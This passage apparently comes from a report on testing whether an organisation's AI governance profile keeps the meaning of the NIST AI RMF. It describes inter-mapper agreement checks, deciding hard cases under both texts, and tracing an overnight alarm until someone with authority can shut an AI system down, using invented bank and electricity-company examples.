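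The list of 20 disagreements is the most useful result. One mapper might think that a memo defining who can switch a system off satisfies MANAGE 2.4, while the other thinks there must also be a way to switch it off. Their disagreement would expose a narrowing that the label "equal" had hidden. If the mappers use all five set relations, the reviewer should first read the pairs that one called equal and the other called intersecting, because a company might drop a control if a pair is labeled "equal".

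However, kappa measures consistency, not accuracy. Two mappers with the same training could agree on everything and both be wrong to accept the memo. They could also miss a weakened duty if they compared topics rather than requirements. A crosswalk maker will probably get a higher kappa by hiring two close colleagues than by hiring an engineer and a lawyer, but the engineer and the lawyer will find more problems.

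The nearest published example is a review of a finished mapping. Stanfield, in *Evaluating Control-Based AI Governance in Cybersecurity GRC Programs*, asked ten experts to assess a set of 16 AI governance controls. Nine accepted the alignment with the AI RMF's functions, and seven found the assignments to SP 800-53 families technically defensible. This agreement is easier to get than agreement between independent mappers, because the experts were judging an existing mapping. The AI RMF also has only four functions, so a control can belong under the right one and still omit most of the outcome it is supposed to achieve.

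At five minutes a pair, 100 pairs would take each mapper a little over eight hours. The mappers would then need perhaps another day to discuss their disagreements and correct the crosswalk.

### Deciding hard cases twice

The most direct test is to look for a case where the AI RMF calls for action and the profile doesn't. The reviewer collects difficult situations, then asks one group what the AI RMF calls for in each and another group what the profile calls for.

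Simons and Broniatowski's hard cases are a good start for a bank. Suppose its profile has turned the framework into this control: every quarter, the bank checks the system's accuracy and approval ratios, and investigates if accuracy is below 95 percent or a ratio is below 0.8. The groups might decide as follows:

| Case | Under the AI RMF | Under the profile |
|---|---|---|
| A borderline refusal has a weak justification | Act. MEASURE 2.9 covers explaining the model and interpreting its output in context | No action. One refusal hardly changes the accuracy |
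| One group's approval ratio is 0.82 and nobody knows why | Act. MEASURE 2.11 covers evaluating fairness and bias | No action. The ratio is above 0.8 |
| Underwriters accept whatever the copilot drafts | Act. MAP 3.5 covers assessing human oversight | No action. The control doesn't cover the underwriters |
| The copilot misspells a street name and the underwriter corrects it | No action | No action |

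The profile has lost meaning in three of the four cases. The misspelling helps identify groups that always answer "act", because such groups would make any profile look bad.

People differ in caution, so the groups might decide differently for reasons unrelated to the texts. To control for this, the reviewer can have each group decide half the cases under the AI RMF and the other half under the profile, with the halves swapped between groups. Where the AI RMF depends on the organisation's risk tolerance, both groups also need to know what that tolerance is. Otherwise they may disagree because they have imagined different organisations.

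In principle, hard cases can reveal all five forms of loss. They are especially good at exposing proxies, such as the approval ratio here, and weakened duties, because a group has to decide whether "consider a pause" requires anyone to pause. To find misplaced duties, the reviewer must also ask who would take the action and whether that person could.

A single case in which the profile fails proves that meaning was lost, but finding no such case is much weaker evidence that meaning was kept. If a profile fails in one situation out of ten, a reviewer who picks 20 situations at random still has a 12 percent chance of missing every failure. Choosing cases near the edges of the profile's definitions, or asking someone who dislikes the profile to suggest a few, improves the odds of finding a failure. Reviewers still can't test situations that nobody has imagined, which are a large part of the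 reason for having a broad framework.

With 20 cases, two texts, three people using each text and 15 minutes per decision, the test takes 30 hours of work. Language models could reduce that time. A reviewer could repeat Simons and Broniatowski's simulation with the AI RMF in some prompts, the profile in others and neither text in the rest. Comparing the responses would suggest which cases the profile handles differently, and the responses without either text would show how the model answers from its training alone. People should then decide the cases where the responses differ, since two models could easily produce the same wrong reading.

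A reviewer who can run only one test of the text should probably choose this one, because it checks for lost meaning directly rather than through signs of it.

### Following an alarm to someone who can stop the system

The remaining test leaves the text behind. The reviewer picks a warning sign, finds the person who would see it first, and follows the warning until somebody stops the system and the people using it learn of the decision. At the electricity company, a night in storm season might go like this:

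| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:10 am | An operator sees three strange recommendations in a row and rejects them |
| 2:30 am | The operator tells the shift supervisor, who runs the disconnection drills but has no authority to take the system out of use |
| 2:45 am | The supervisor calls the duty manager, who needs the chief engineer's approval and leaves a message |
| 7:20 am | The chief engineer wakes up, reads the message and approves |
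| 7:50 am | The order reaches the control room, and an operator disconnects the system in 40 seconds |

In this invented example, the company's drill log would show that operators can disconnect the system in under a minute. But it took them five hours and 40 minutes, nearly all of it spent finding someone with the authority to approve the shutdown. The company could fix this by letting the supervisor stop the system and allowing only the chief engineer to decide whether to restart it.

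Tracing an alarm is the best of these tests for finding a duty assigned to someone who can't perform it. A profile may tell the system owner to "ensure" that a failing system stops, and that wording will pass every comparison with the AI RMF. Tracing the alarm shows whether the owner can switch the system off, can phone someone who can, or can do neither.

In the simulation, only 3 of 30 responses from system owners had a strong connection to authority, while all 30 from enterprise executives did. A reviewer who interviews the chief executive first will therefore probably hear that the company can stop any system at once, so it is better to start with the operator on the night shift.

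Many professionals apparently don't know how such a trace would end. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 56 percent of respondents did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39 percent did not know whether they had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems when things go wrong. ISACA, an association for people in fields such as IT audit and security, did not limit the survey to staff who would give or carry out a shutdown order, so some of their organisations may have a good process that the respondents never needed to learn. Even a good process doesn't help much, though, if the person who notices a problem overnight has never heard of it.

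The trace begins with an alarm, so it won't reveal dangers that don't trigger one. If the system's advice becomes slightly worse over six months, the operator may have nothing to report. A company could also have a fast, well-rehearsed process for handling the wrong warning signs because its profile had narrowed "safe" to mean no injuries to staff. And because stopping the system in an exercise has no real consequences, it doesn't show whether an executive would stop it during a real storm, when doing so could mean longer power cuts and a difficult conversation with the regulator.

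Following one alarm through documents and interviews takes about half a day. A live exercise takes operators away from their work and could cause the problem it is meant to prevent, so the company can run it on a training simulator, or on a calm day with a second crew ready to take over. The reviewer should still make the telephone calls at night, without warning the people who are supposed to answer.
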